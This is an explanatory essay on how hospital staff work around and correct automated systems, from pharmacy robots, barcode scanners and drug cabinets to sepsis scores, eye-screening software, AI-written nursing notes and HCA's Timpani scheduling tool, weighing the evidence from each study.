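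Technicians and pharmacists worked around the robot when it took more than a few minutes to deliver a medicine. They went to the terminal at the back and released the medicine through the emergency chute, ahead of everyone else's requests. This got medicines to patients sooner but made the assistants wait longer.

#### A fault that staff blamed on people

The vendor later fitted a longer feed belt, which let the assistants scan up to 60 items at once and leave the robot to store them. After that, the robot sometimes delivered the wrong medicine. Barrett and colleagues thought the cause looked digital, but the pharmacists and technicians assumed that the "robot can't get it wrong" and stood over the assistants while they loaded it. A pharmacy manager who watched them came to find their difficulties unsurprising, because features of the system made loading harder than it looked. Nobody had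 found the cause when the fieldwork ended.

The staff noticed this fault, but it was not repaired because they attributed it to the wrong part of the process. The case also bears out Star and Strauss's warning about making work visible. Senior colleagues had paid little attention to how the assistants worked until the new errors appeared, but then watched them closely and gave them detailed instructions.

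Both pharmacies still improved on dispensing efficiency and overall error rates, the targets that had justified the robots. A pharmacy can serve patients faster even while its assistants walk back and forth to report jams. "We forgot about them," the pharmacy manager admitted of the assistants. An overseer who looked only at the two targets would see a success and have no reason to ask about the assistants.

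There is reason for some caution about the improvement. One pharmacy got its robot at a reduced price under an agreement that included a research programme, and academics in that programme compared errors and efficiency before and after installation. The senior pharmacists were also keen supporters of the robots. The gains may still be real, but independent measurements would be more convincing. Barrett and colleagues were studying relations between occupations, so they describe jams in detail but don't report how often they happened.

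### How barcode scanning should work

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe seven steps:

1. The nurse scans her identity badge to open the system.
2. She collects the medicines from the supply area.
3. She checks their labels against the electronic list of what the patient is due.
4. She scans the barcode on each medicine.
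5. She scans the patient's wristband.
6. She gives the patient the medicines.
7. She records them as given.

If the patient, medicine and order do not match, the system sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake, perhaps by fetching the right medicine, or override the alert and enter a reason. She can also override the scan when a barcode is missing or unreadable.

#### Fifteen ways round it

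The researchers studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched medication rounds, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff and attended meetings about the scanners. They also took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how its medication process could fail, and read a month of override logs from four hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround.

Seven of these workarounds leave out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, the nurse does the steps in the wrong order, recording a dose as given before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven add or change a step. Nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes that staff had stuck to doorjambs, clipboards and the scanner itself, and some wore several copies on a sleeve. Others took all of a patient's medicines out of their packets and put the barcodes together to scan them in one motion. If the patient could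 not take everything, unlabelled tablets stayed on the cart, and more collected as it went from room to room.

Nurses used some workarounds to avoid disturbing patients, such as turning off the audible alarm or not scanning a sleeping patient's wristband. But a nurse who does either may miss a warning that she has the wrong patient.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of workarounds. Many were ordinary faults, such as crinkled labels, chewed wristbands and lost wireless connections. Others came from a poor fit between the scanner and the rest of the hospital. Some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and could not see the alarm. Some packets had a label reminding staff to scan the barcode, but the label covered the barcode. The pharmacy might also send two 20 mg tablets when the scanner accepted only the barcode for a 40 mg tablet.

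A workaround can make the original fault worse. Some machines' batteries failed, so staff kept the machines charging continually, which made the batteries fail faster. One hospital system eventually replaced the batteries in every machine.

#### What the override logs missed

Nurses overrode the barcode check for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and on 4.2% of the occasions when they gave a patient medicines. These figures come from logs, so they cover only the workarounds that nurses reported to the computer. Koppel and colleagues identified 13 of their 15 types of workaround through observation, but found evidence of only three in the override logs.

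The reasons in the logs were not very informative either. The researchers could assign a cause to 31,772 medication overrides, but for 24,620 of these the log recorded only that the barcode would not scan. An overseer could not tell whether the fault was in the label, the scanner or something else. A nurse with a patient waiting has little reason to choose carefully from a menu, and the researchers warn that the entries can show that a cause exists but not how common it is.

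Honest overrides can also count against a ward. A dashboard that ranks wards by the share of doses they scan would make a ward where nurses scan stickers look better than one where they report broken wristbands.

In their catalogue of workarounds, Koppel and colleagues judged which errors each type might cause but did not measure how often those errors occurred. The scanners were also early models, and the vendors changed some hardware and software in response to the findings.

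Newer research suggests that many of the same problems remain. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All 11 reported barriers to scanning, including dead batteries, damaged wristbands and carts that could not enter isolation rooms, and eight reported workarounds. The review also lists comparing the scanning performance of different wards and nurses as a barrier. It covers studies published by November 2022, some of them much older, so its findings may not apply to the scanners hospitals use now. But Taft, Rudd and Thraen (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, identified ten persistent hazards and inefficiencies in a study of 32 nurses in two American health systems.

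The barriers also affect how often nurses scan. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* draws on interviews with 27 nurses on three wards chosen for their different levels of scanner use. Scanning rates were low on all three wards, even the one that scanned most.

### New problems for nurses in a children's hospital

Barcode scanning can also take away methods nurses had used to solve problems. Holden and colleagues (2013), in *Automation and adaptation*, observed and interviewed nurses in three units of a children's hospital after it introduced barcode scanning. Some nurses found new uses for the system and solved old problems with it. In other cases, the system blocked a method they had relied on, and they turned to a riskier workaround to get the same result. The system also created new problems, some of which they could not solve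 well.

A workaround may not be a departure from a safe routine. Nurses were adapting to missing medicines and unclear orders long before they had scanners. When designers removed one of those adaptations without fixing the underlying problem, nurses had to find another. A hospital that counts workarounds only after installing scanners will not know which old ones the scanners replaced, or whether those were safer.

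The study took place in a single hospital after the change, so its account of what nurses did before relies partly on their memories. The study is better evidence of how problem solving shifted than of whether patients became safer.

### The Dutch count

The largest of these observation studies took place in four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports on 5,793 doses that 272 nurses gave to 1,230 patients. Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of them, or 62.7%. The team's earlier paper on the same doses gives a slightly higher figure, 66%, in its conclusion.

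Three pharmacy students collected the data after training and an examination. They went round with the nurses, noted each dose, and afterwards compared their notes with the ward's procedures and the doctors' prescriptions. The nurses knew that someone was observing them but not exactly what the observer was recording. Under van der Veen and colleagues' protocol, the students were to be introduced as monitors of the ward's medicine distribution system.

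The most common workarounds (36%) were procedural, such as scanning nothing at all. Another 28% involved scanning patients, for instance when they had no wristband, and 11% involved scanning medicines or ignored alerts. When deciding how many doses to observe, the team had assumed that workarounds would occur in 8% of them, but the actual rate was nearly eight times as high. These were specialists who had run a pilot study, and a manager who has only read the ward's protocol is unlikely to estimate the rate any better.

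#### Workarounds and medication errors

Doses with workarounds were also more likely to involve errors. Van der Veen and colleagues found an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The odds of an error are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. These odds were about three times as high when there was a workaround, but the risk was not necessarily three times as high. If 5% of doses without a workaround contained an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply errors in about 14% of doses with one. If 30% of doses without a workaround contained an error, it would imply about 57%, which is less than double.

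"Adjusted" means the statistical model allowed for other differences between the doses. The team planned to adjust for the hospital, type of ward, day, time of round, class of drug, route and number of drugs per patient. The analysis also took into account that doses given by the same nurse, or to the same patient, tend to be similar. The association is strong, the estimate is quite precise, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

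Confounding is more plausible. The planned adjustments did not include the number of patients per nurse, the factor most strongly associated with workarounds in the later paper. A nurse with too many patients may both skip the scanner and forget a dose, without the first causing the second.

Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, while 8% were drugs that nobody had ordered and 6% were wrong doses. Scanning is best known for catching a wrong drug or a wrong patient. It could also help with omissions if the screen shows the nurse what is still due, but an overworked nurse seems more likely to miss a dose for some other reason.

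The study's definitions may also have inflated the association. The protocol counts forgetting a patient as a workaround, but if that patient was due a dose, the nurse has also omitted it, so the same event counts as both a workaround and a medication error. The protocol also defines medication errors to include departures from hospital policy, so some workarounds, which are departures from ward procedure, may count as errors by definition. The published abstract does not report these overlapping events separately, so readers cannot tell how much of the odds ratio they explain.

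Skipping the scanner is still risky, because the nurse loses a check designed to catch mistakes. The Dutch data support this, but the 3.06 figure is a poor estimate of how many errors a hospital would prevent if every nurse complied.

#### When workarounds were more common

The later paper compared doses with and without workarounds to see which conditions went with them. The main results were these:

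| Condition | Compared with | Adjusted odds ratio for a workaround (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
| Round between 6 and 10 p.m. | 6 to 10 a.m. | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Round between 2 and 6 p.m. | 6 to 10 a.m. | 1.60 (1.05–2.45) |
| Monday | Sunday | 2.59 (1.51–4.44) |
| Medicine not given by mouth | Given by mouth | 1.28 (1.05–1.57) |

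Wednesdays and Saturdays were also worse than Sundays. Neither a nurse's experience nor the share of medicines that came with a barcode made a significant difference, which counts against inexperience and missing barcodes as explanations.

Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that hospitals should concentrate on workload, and the odds ratio of 5.61 for patients per nurse seems to support them. But because workarounds were so common, the odds ratio overstates how much more likely they were on a busy shift. If half of the doses on a well-staffed shift involved a workaround, it would imply about 85% on a busy one.

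Some of the apparent effect of staffing may also come from other differences between the hospitals. The four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each had its own software and scanning rules. The model did not include the hospital as a separate factor. Hiring more nurses could well help, but the study does not show that it would reduce workarounds by as much as the odds ratio suggests.

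### Drug cabinets and overrides

An override is a built-in way for staff to bypass a drug cabinet's checks. In many hospitals, a pharmacist must review the doctor's order before the cabinet releases the medicine. That review may catch an allergy or a dangerous dose, but a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for it, so hospitals let nurses skip it for some medicines.

Automated dispensing cabinets can save nurses work. For *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, researchers observed staff at Kuopio University Hospital in Finland before and after it introduced 32 cabinets. Afterwards, nurses in the anaesthesia and surgical unit spent an average of 32 minutes less per eight-hour shift dispensing and preparing medicines. Of the 346 nurses who were sent a survey, 81 answered, and 68 of those were satisfied with the cabinets. But only 42% of respondents in the surgical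 unit thought the cabinets made their work easier, despite the time saved there, compared with nearly 80% in intensive care.

The evidence on safety is less favourable. Atey, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists’ Activities, and the Emergency Department*, found contradictory results. Some cabinets were less effective at preventing errors than hoped, and others introduced new kinds of error, such as choosing the wrong medicine. They also note that staff may make errors when they override alerts or bypass safety features. Their account of cabinets gives no figure for how often this happens, and the 10.3% from Koppel and colleagues cannot be used instead because it measures overrides of barcode scanning.

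An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing why nurses override. A high rate might come from an emergency department full of urgent cases, a slow pharmacy or a short list of restricted drugs. The cabinet's record may look the same whether nurses are compensating for a fault, such as orders reaching the cabinet late, or skipping a check that works to save a minute.

#### The death at Vanderbilt

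An override became part of a criminal case after the death of Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. In December 2017, a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to a drug cabinet to get Murphey the sedative Versed before a scan. Vaught typed the first two letters of the brand name, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she did not find it, she used the override, typed the letters again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

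Vaught admitted her mistake. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and pointed to the warnings she had missed, including one on the cap of the vial. The drug was also a powder that she had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. She said in her defence that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, partly because of technical problems with the cabinets. In 2022 a jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge than reckless homicide. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

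The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The prosecution focused on one nurse's failure to read a label, while Vaught described a hospital where nurses used overrides daily, so that a safeguard for emergencies had become a routine way of getting medicines. These accounts can both be true, and if overrides were as common as she said, a nurse who saw an override warning would have had little reason to think she was doing something unusual.

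The hospital did not report the medication error to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip the following year. The cabinet had logged the override at the time, but only within the hospital. The prosecution alarmed many nurses, who feared that admitting a mistake could now lead to a criminal charge.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, recommends that nurses enter at least five characters of a drug's name before a cabinet shows matching medicines on override. American Nurse describes a children's health system that adopted this remedy. Typing five letters of "Versed" would not have brought up vecuronium. The rule makes it harder to choose the wrong drug, but does not address late orders or the other reasons nurses use overrides.

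A case like this shows how an override can contribute to a death, but it can't show how dangerous overrides usually are, because overrides that get a patient the right drug in time don't lead to trials.

### Do workarounds endanger patients or protect them?

Those who see workarounds as a danger can point to the benefits of the checks that staff skip. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) cites studies in which scanning reduced medication errors by 65% to 86%. It also describes errors in hospitals that had scanners, some of them after staff had used workarounds or overridden alerts. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* cites a British study in which scanning dramatically increased the share of patients whose identity staff checked, which suggests that many nurses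 without scanners had not been checking at all.

Other people think hospitals would be less safe if staff stopped adapting. Many nurses in the Australian ethnography *I know I shouldn't but …* regarded workarounds both as the mark of an expert, attentive nurse and as unsafe departures from the rules. The researchers argue that workarounds are inevitable and that disapproval of them may contribute to harm, because nurses become stressed and do not discuss them openly. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on what nurses said and did, and the study was not designed to measure what happened to their patients.

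More direct support comes from cancer care. *Oncology technology risks extend beyond patient harm*, an article about a 2026 study by Recsky and colleagues, reports that nurses often contained technology problems through extra coordination and monitoring, and that this work went largely unrecognised. These nurses added a check that the system lacked, which is almost the opposite of scanning a sticker to get around one.

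Much of the dispute comes from using one word for both compensation and bypass. It is hard to see how leaving a wrong order uncorrected would make a patient safer, but scanning a barcode on a doorjamb removes a protection, even when the nurse has a good reason. The Dutch researchers counted departures from scanning procedure, so their result bears mainly on bypass. It would be a mistake to use their odds ratio as evidence against nurses who catch a prescribing system's errors.

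Even a bypass may be the best choice available. If the scanner's battery is dead and a patient needs a painkiller, the nurse can either give the dose unscanned, after reading the wristband and label herself, or make the patient wait. A fair test would compare giving the unscanned dose with waiting for another scanner, but the Dutch study compares unscanned doses with doses that nurses gave when nothing stopped them from scanning. Those doses were probably easier to give correctly, scanned or not.

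The observers also had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and van der Veen and colleagues report that they never had to. This is somewhat reassuring, because they watched more than 3,600 doses with workarounds. But the observers compared each round with the prescriptions only afterwards, so they could easily have missed a wrong dose as it happened. They also did not follow up on whether omitted or mistaken doses harmed patients.

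The observers' presence may have changed the numbers too. People tend to follow rules more closely when someone is watching, so the true rate of workarounds may be higher than 62.7%. The nurses were not told the purpose of the study, which should have reduced this effect, but they probably still took some extra care with medicines while a pharmacy student watched. It is harder to guess how observation affected the link between workarounds and errors. The study may have underestimated the danger if nurses gave up their most careless shortcuts while observed, but being watched may also have distracted them and caused more errors.

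Bypassing a working scanner probably puts patients at some additional risk, but it is much less certain that making nurses scan would remove that risk. A hospital could test this by fixing one cause of bypassing at a time. For example, it could give half its wards waterproof wristbands and compare scanning and medication errors with the other half. If scanning improved but errors did not fall, the hospital would do better to examine the nurses' workload.

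## Fieldwork with clinical decision tools

Researchers who study clinical decision tools depend heavily on interviews, because asking is often the only way to learn what someone thought of a doubtful warning. An observer can count how often a nurse scans a sticker instead of a wristband, but cannot tell when she has looked at a patient's sepsis score, decided it is wrong and carried on with her round.

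### Sepsis Watch at Duke

One of the fullest accounts concerns Sepsis Watch, a program that estimates which patients are developing sepsis. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using it in the emergency department in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was already studying the project. Her paper *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation to explain why doctors wanted help. No single test confirms sepsis, blood cultures take a day or more, and one clinician told her that diagnosis often came down to "gut instinct". Treatment is simpler because doctors can follow a standard "bundle" of care that includes antibiotics.

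Every hour, the software uses the test results, vital signs, medicines and earlier illnesses in the patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet shows each patient as a coloured card: black for those who already meet the definition, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.

Rapid response nurses, not emergency doctors, watch the cards. These nurses usually help when a ward patient suddenly gets worse, and they follow the emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital. When a card is black or red, a nurse reads the patient's chart and calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete each item in the bundle.

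Duke had good reason to have a person relay alerts to doctors by telephone. Elish reports that nurses there had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier warning system, and that many of the clinicians she interviewed worried about "alarm fatigue". Doctors find a colleague's call harder to ignore than a pop-up window, which they can close without reading.

#### Making the calls

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, reports interviews with seven emergency doctors and eight rapid response nurses, which began four months after the system's launch. The nurses had trained thoroughly in the software and the procedure, but they worked out for themselves how to phone a busy doctor they had never met about a patient they had never seen. They saved up several patients from one area to discuss in a single call and avoided phoning just before a shift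 change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. One nurse would mention the patient's cough and the tests the doctor had already ordered, to show that she had read the chart.

Some doctors were suspicious at first when the nurses called. They asked who was calling and whether the call had to do with a lawsuit, because they feared that a patient they decided not to treat might turn out to have sepsis. Others asked why the software rated a patient who didn't look septic as high risk. The nurse couldn't tell them, because the tablet showed her a colour but no reasons for it.

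*Repairing Innovation* (2020), which Elish wrote with Elizabeth Anne Watkins for the research institute Data & Society, calls all this "repair work". The term is based on a literal reading of the technology industry's word "disruption". PS News (2023) explains in an account of the two-year study that disruption is also a form of breakage, which somebody has to repair.

At Duke, Sepsis Watch disrupted working relationships. Rapid response nurses and emergency doctors previously had little to do with each other. Now a nurse with a tablet had to suggest to a doctor that he might have missed something in a patient he had just examined, without seeming to give him orders. Elish and Watkins found that the nurses did most of the work of repairing these relationships. They smoothed over differences of rank and performed emotional labour, the effort of managing feelings as part of a job. They also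 used their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Elish and Watkins count this work as part of the innovation, although it earns far less credit than building the model.

Repair work includes more than compensating for the software's faults. Calling the doctor was an official duty, and a nurse who tactfully passes on a correct warning isn't correcting an error. She is compensating only if the score is wrong and her reading of the chart keeps anyone from acting on it. The distinction matters to an overseer because nurses would still need to pass on warnings tactfully even if the model were perfect.

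#### The score and the telephone call

A researcher evaluating Sepsis Watch by itself would compare its scores with the patients' later diagnoses. That test is necessary, but the doctors received telephone calls rather than scores, and the interviews revealed several differences between the calls and the scores.

After a red card appeared, nurses sometimes waited for more information in the record before ringing a doctor, because they did not feel confident calling with so little. A doctor in the middle of a resuscitation might then be out of reach for another hour or two. A test of the software would count the warning as given when the card turned red, perhaps hours before anyone in the emergency department heard about it.

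The extra step also makes missed cases hard to trace. One doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting any call about them, and did not know how Sepsis Watch had missed them. The model may have rated them as low risk, or they may have had red cards while the nurse was still waiting for a blood result. The doctor would not have received a call in either case, and so could not tell which had happened.

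Sandhu also quotes an emergency doctor who had noticed that a call tended to come about an hour after an order for blood cultures, which doctors place when they already suspect infection. If the doctor was right about the pattern, the software's warnings partly reflected doctors' own suspicions. An accurate warning of this kind can count as a success in an accuracy figure even if it tells the doctor nothing new.

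The staff also described benefits. Nurses thought Sepsis Watch was more accurate than the warning scores they had used before, and they enjoyed the detective work. Doctors who distrusted a particular warning said they still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. They thought the tool would be more useful to junior doctors, or to hospitals with fewer resources than Duke. A small hospital would need the nurses as well as the software, however, which would make the tool harder to adopt. Staff time was the largest resource Duke's project required, according to *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* (2022).

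After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to ring doctors who had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and the developers gave nurses more room on the tablet for written comments. Neither change altered the model, so retesting its accuracy would have given the same result.

Both groups of researchers were close to the people who built the tool. Five of Sandhu's co-authors are named inventors of the model, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the programme. Elish co-wrote another paper with the developers, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). This closeness probably explains why the accounts are so detailed. It is a reason to be cautious about the praise, but there is little reason to distrust the reports of delays and missed calls, which the developers had no motive to invent. Interviews also cannot show whether more patients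 survived.

### Correcting a fault or using judgement

A porter can see when a bed has stopped a robot, but a nurse who disagrees with a risk score may never find out whether she or the software was right. Sepsis Watch is meant to warn staff before a patient looks ill, so a patient looking well is not evidence of a false alarm. One Duke nurse complained that doctors didn't understand this and would not treat patients whose vital signs were stable. If a doctor does give antibiotics and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may never have had sepsis.

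Compensating for a decision tool is also mostly mental. A robot's log will contain a four-minute pause, but a doctor may read and dismiss a warning in a few seconds without touching anything. The patient's chart will record the doctor's decision, but it is less likely to record that the tool's score supported the opposite one, or how much thought it took to override the score.

Workers who overrule a tool's score may not think of this as correcting it. Nurses pick up signs that software misses, such as a patient's facial expression or smell, as a nursing dean points out in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press story republished by the Indianapolis Business Journal. A nurse who weighs a score against those signs is treating it like any other piece of information, such as a thermometer reading, so asking her to report every score she disagreed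 with would be a little like asking her to report every reading that didn't worry her.

Some software gives nurses no way to record their disagreement. In a union survey described by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. A wrong score then stays on the record, and the nurse's disagreement shows only in how she treats the patient.

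Constantly correcting a system can also weaken the judgement workers need to correct it. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Associated Press that there were so many false alarms that it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate. She makes a similar complaint about sepsis alerts in the magazine of her union, National Nurses United, so the two articles count as one witness. If her experience is common, a hospital cannot assume that its nurses are still telling accurate alerts from false ones.

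### Eye screening in Thailand

A decision tool sometimes stops as visibly as a robot does. Google developed software to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes, and tried it in Thai clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of them. They did the fieldwork in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, in partnership with Thailand's health ministry, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

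Before the software arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eye, made a first assessment and sent the image to an eye specialist for review. Nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs, although most felt comfortable judging whether disease was present.

The software could read a photograph on the spot, but it rejected unclear images, a sensible precaution because a guess from a blurred image might miss disease. Clear photographs were hard to take in clinics without a properly dark room, and nurses found that the software rejected some images they could read themselves. The procedure then required a referral to a specialist, even if the nurse had seen nothing wrong. This could mean a trip to a hospital and a lost day's work for the patient. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part to spare them the trip.

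Rejected images are easier to count than ignored sepsis scores, but it is harder to find out what the nurse did after a rejection. If she tries again and gets a usable photograph, an evaluation may omit the first attempt. If she talks the patient out of screening, there is no photograph to evaluate.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that, in a trial in Thailand's national screening programme, the software was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened patients' sight. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral. That total includes patients with signs of disease, patients with poor eyesight and patients whose photographs the software could not grade. A health ministry therefore can't tell from the accuracy figure or the referral total how many people had to see a specialist because of a bad photograph.

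The trial and the fieldwork are compatible, because the software could be very good at reading clear photographs in clinics that struggled to take them. Beede and colleagues argue for studying a tool in the clinic alongside trials of its accuracy. Their criticism is more convincing because Google employed the lead researchers, who had little to gain from finding fault with the company's product.

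### A nurse who recorded her corrections

*Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* describes three projects in which clinical staff did work that evaluations of AI tend to overlook. Only one involved a tool in regular use. In another, family doctors helped design software to predict which patients might stop antidepressant treatment. Some did not know what to do with a high-risk prediction, and others would have brought in colleagues to follow up with the patient. The third project was an experiment in which wrong recommendations about antidepressants affected the accuracy of mental health clinicians' decisions.

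The tool in regular use searched patients' records and produced a recurring list of people who might have advanced heart failure. Staff had to work on the tool before it could find anyone. The stages of heart failure have no sharp boundaries, and the evidence for a patient's stage is spread across several record systems. A cardiology fellow, a doctor training in the specialty, read patients' notes and labelled a set of cases so the team could test the algorithm, and one participant said that "chart review takes time."

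Once the tool was running, a nurse went through each list and decided who should see a specialist. She then found each patient's current doctor, explained the risk and followed up to book an appointment if the doctor agreed. The team had considered automating more of this but ran into legal and compliance problems.

The nurse also dealt with exceptions. The software classed one patient as stage D, the most advanced stage, and she could see that this was because the patient had been in hospital five times. But the stays were for Covid-19, or for treatment on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, and the patient had recovered, so she dismissed the referral. The software's data on the stays was correct but its classification was wrong, and noticing the error required knowing what the stays were for.

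This case stands out because the nurse's job included recording the correct stage for every patient she reviewed, and the team used her labels to evaluate the model. Her corrections reached people who could change the software, and she didn't have to file an incident report or decide whether a misclassified patient was serious enough to mention.

Her labels were an incomplete check, however. If she reviewed only the patients on the list, her labels could reveal false alarms but not patients the software had missed. She had also seen the software's answer before giving her own, which may have influenced her in doubtful cases. The article argues that hospitals should document work like hers in detail, but it doesn't say how many hours a week the work took.

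### Correcting what AI writes

Nurses and doctors increasingly have to correct text as well as scores. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that 32% of nurses now use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administrative tasks. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records, has piloted software that fills in parts of nurses' charts (American Hospital Association, *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look*). In September 2026 its competitor Oracle offered American nurses an AI agent that writes nursing summaries (Hughes, 2026, *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool*). Ambient scribes, another kind of software, listen to conversations between patients and doctors or nurses and draft the clinical notes.

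*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse based on several nurses' experiences. She tries to make sense of a patient's AI-written summaries and orders, looks for errors and suggests corrections. She never wanted an office job, but she spends much of her time looking at a screen and "fixing outputs". Because Susan is a composite, her story illustrates this work but doesn't show how much of it any one nurse does.

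Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an opinion article from within the industry, gives a much more positive account of nurses using ambient scribes at Advocate Health, an American hospital system. According to the article, more than 80 percent reported meaningful time savings and did less charting after hours. Yet Advocate also requires the nurse who gave the care to review and edit every draft, which is much the same task as Susan's. The two accounts differ on whether the result is worth that work.

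The Advocate figure may well be right, but a time saving doesn't mean there was little to correct. Suppose a note used to take ten minutes to write and now takes four to check. The nurse saves six minutes, but the hospital still depends on four minutes of checking that it may have no record of. If the software gets worse and checking takes seven minutes, she can still truthfully say it saves her time.

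Even a hospital that compared the drafts with the signed notes would have trouble counting the software's faults, because the comparison would show the edits but not the reasons for them. A nurse may change a sentence because the software misheard the patient, because she dislikes the wording, or because she noticed a rash that nobody mentioned aloud. A nurse who reads a draft closely and finds nothing wrong has done just as much checking but leaves no edit.

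The person best placed to check a draft is also not always the one who relies on it. HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, ran a five-hospital test of a tool that summarises patients' information for the nurse taking over at a shift change. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool* describes a screen with the patient's record on one side and the AI-written summary on the other. The layout makes comparison easier, but a nurse who reads the whole record to check the summary saves little time. The nurse going home knows the patient and would probably notice an omission, but the nurse coming on duty may not.

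Professional bodies treat this checking as part of the job. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) describes an American Nurses Association report that makes nurses the final accountable decision-makers and names automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily, as a main risk. This principle protects patients, but it also makes overseers less likely to hear about mistakes. If correcting the draft is simply the nurse's duty, she has no particular reason to report a mistake she has fixed, and any she misses is treated as her own.

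Work that a hospital's software doesn't count can eventually affect staffing. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco, told her union's magazine that she teaches patients throughout their stay. The software that scores how much nursing her patients need counts teaching only when a patient is about to be discharged. She argues that the rest should count towards more time and better staffing. The work of checking AI-written notes could go uncounted in the same way.

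### AI Now and the Timpani scheduling tool

*AI Comes for Nursing* is an openly critical report. The AI Now Institute describes its healthcare research as "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*. Wells and Park argue that AI companies are reorganising nursing hastily and almost covertly, at considerable risk to workers and patients, and that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They also think it is not enough to ask whether a tool meets technical benchmarks. The studies from Duke and Thailand support this last point, although their researchers were much friendlier to the technology.

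The report draws on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary. All participants belonged to National Nurses United, which is more hostile to AI than most American unions, as Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* explains. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common the nurses' experiences are or to compare types of hospital.

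When a nurse in a focus group describes in detail how a tool failed and what she did about it, that is still reasonable evidence that such failures happen, and the hospital learns where to look. Nurses in a group can also remind each other of things no one would think to put on a form. But they may reinforce each other's complaints as well, and a nurse who likes the software may keep quiet among colleagues who don't. Focus groups cannot show whether a tool does more good than harm.

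The limits matter most in the dispute over Timpani, HCA's software for scheduling nurses. Timpani helps determine how many nurses are available to treat patients, though it makes no treatment decisions itself. The American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* describes how it forecasts the staff each unit will need and draws up schedules that account for nurses' skills and preferences. According to HCA Healthcare (2025), the company launched Timpani at nine sites in 2023, and it now operates in more than 130 hospitals.

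Nurses in AI Now's focus groups said that Timpani had scheduled someone for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for time off and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. The month before the report came out, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) had described ignored preferences and staffing concerns at several HCA locations. In the fictional account of Susan's shift, she had asked for the night off, but all week she couldn't find anyone with the authority to override the schedule.

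HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members don't show how well the software works, and that Timpani has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. The first point is fair. El Financiero ran the story under the headline *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (AI "enslaves" nurses in the United States, 2026), a far stronger claim than a few focus groups can support.

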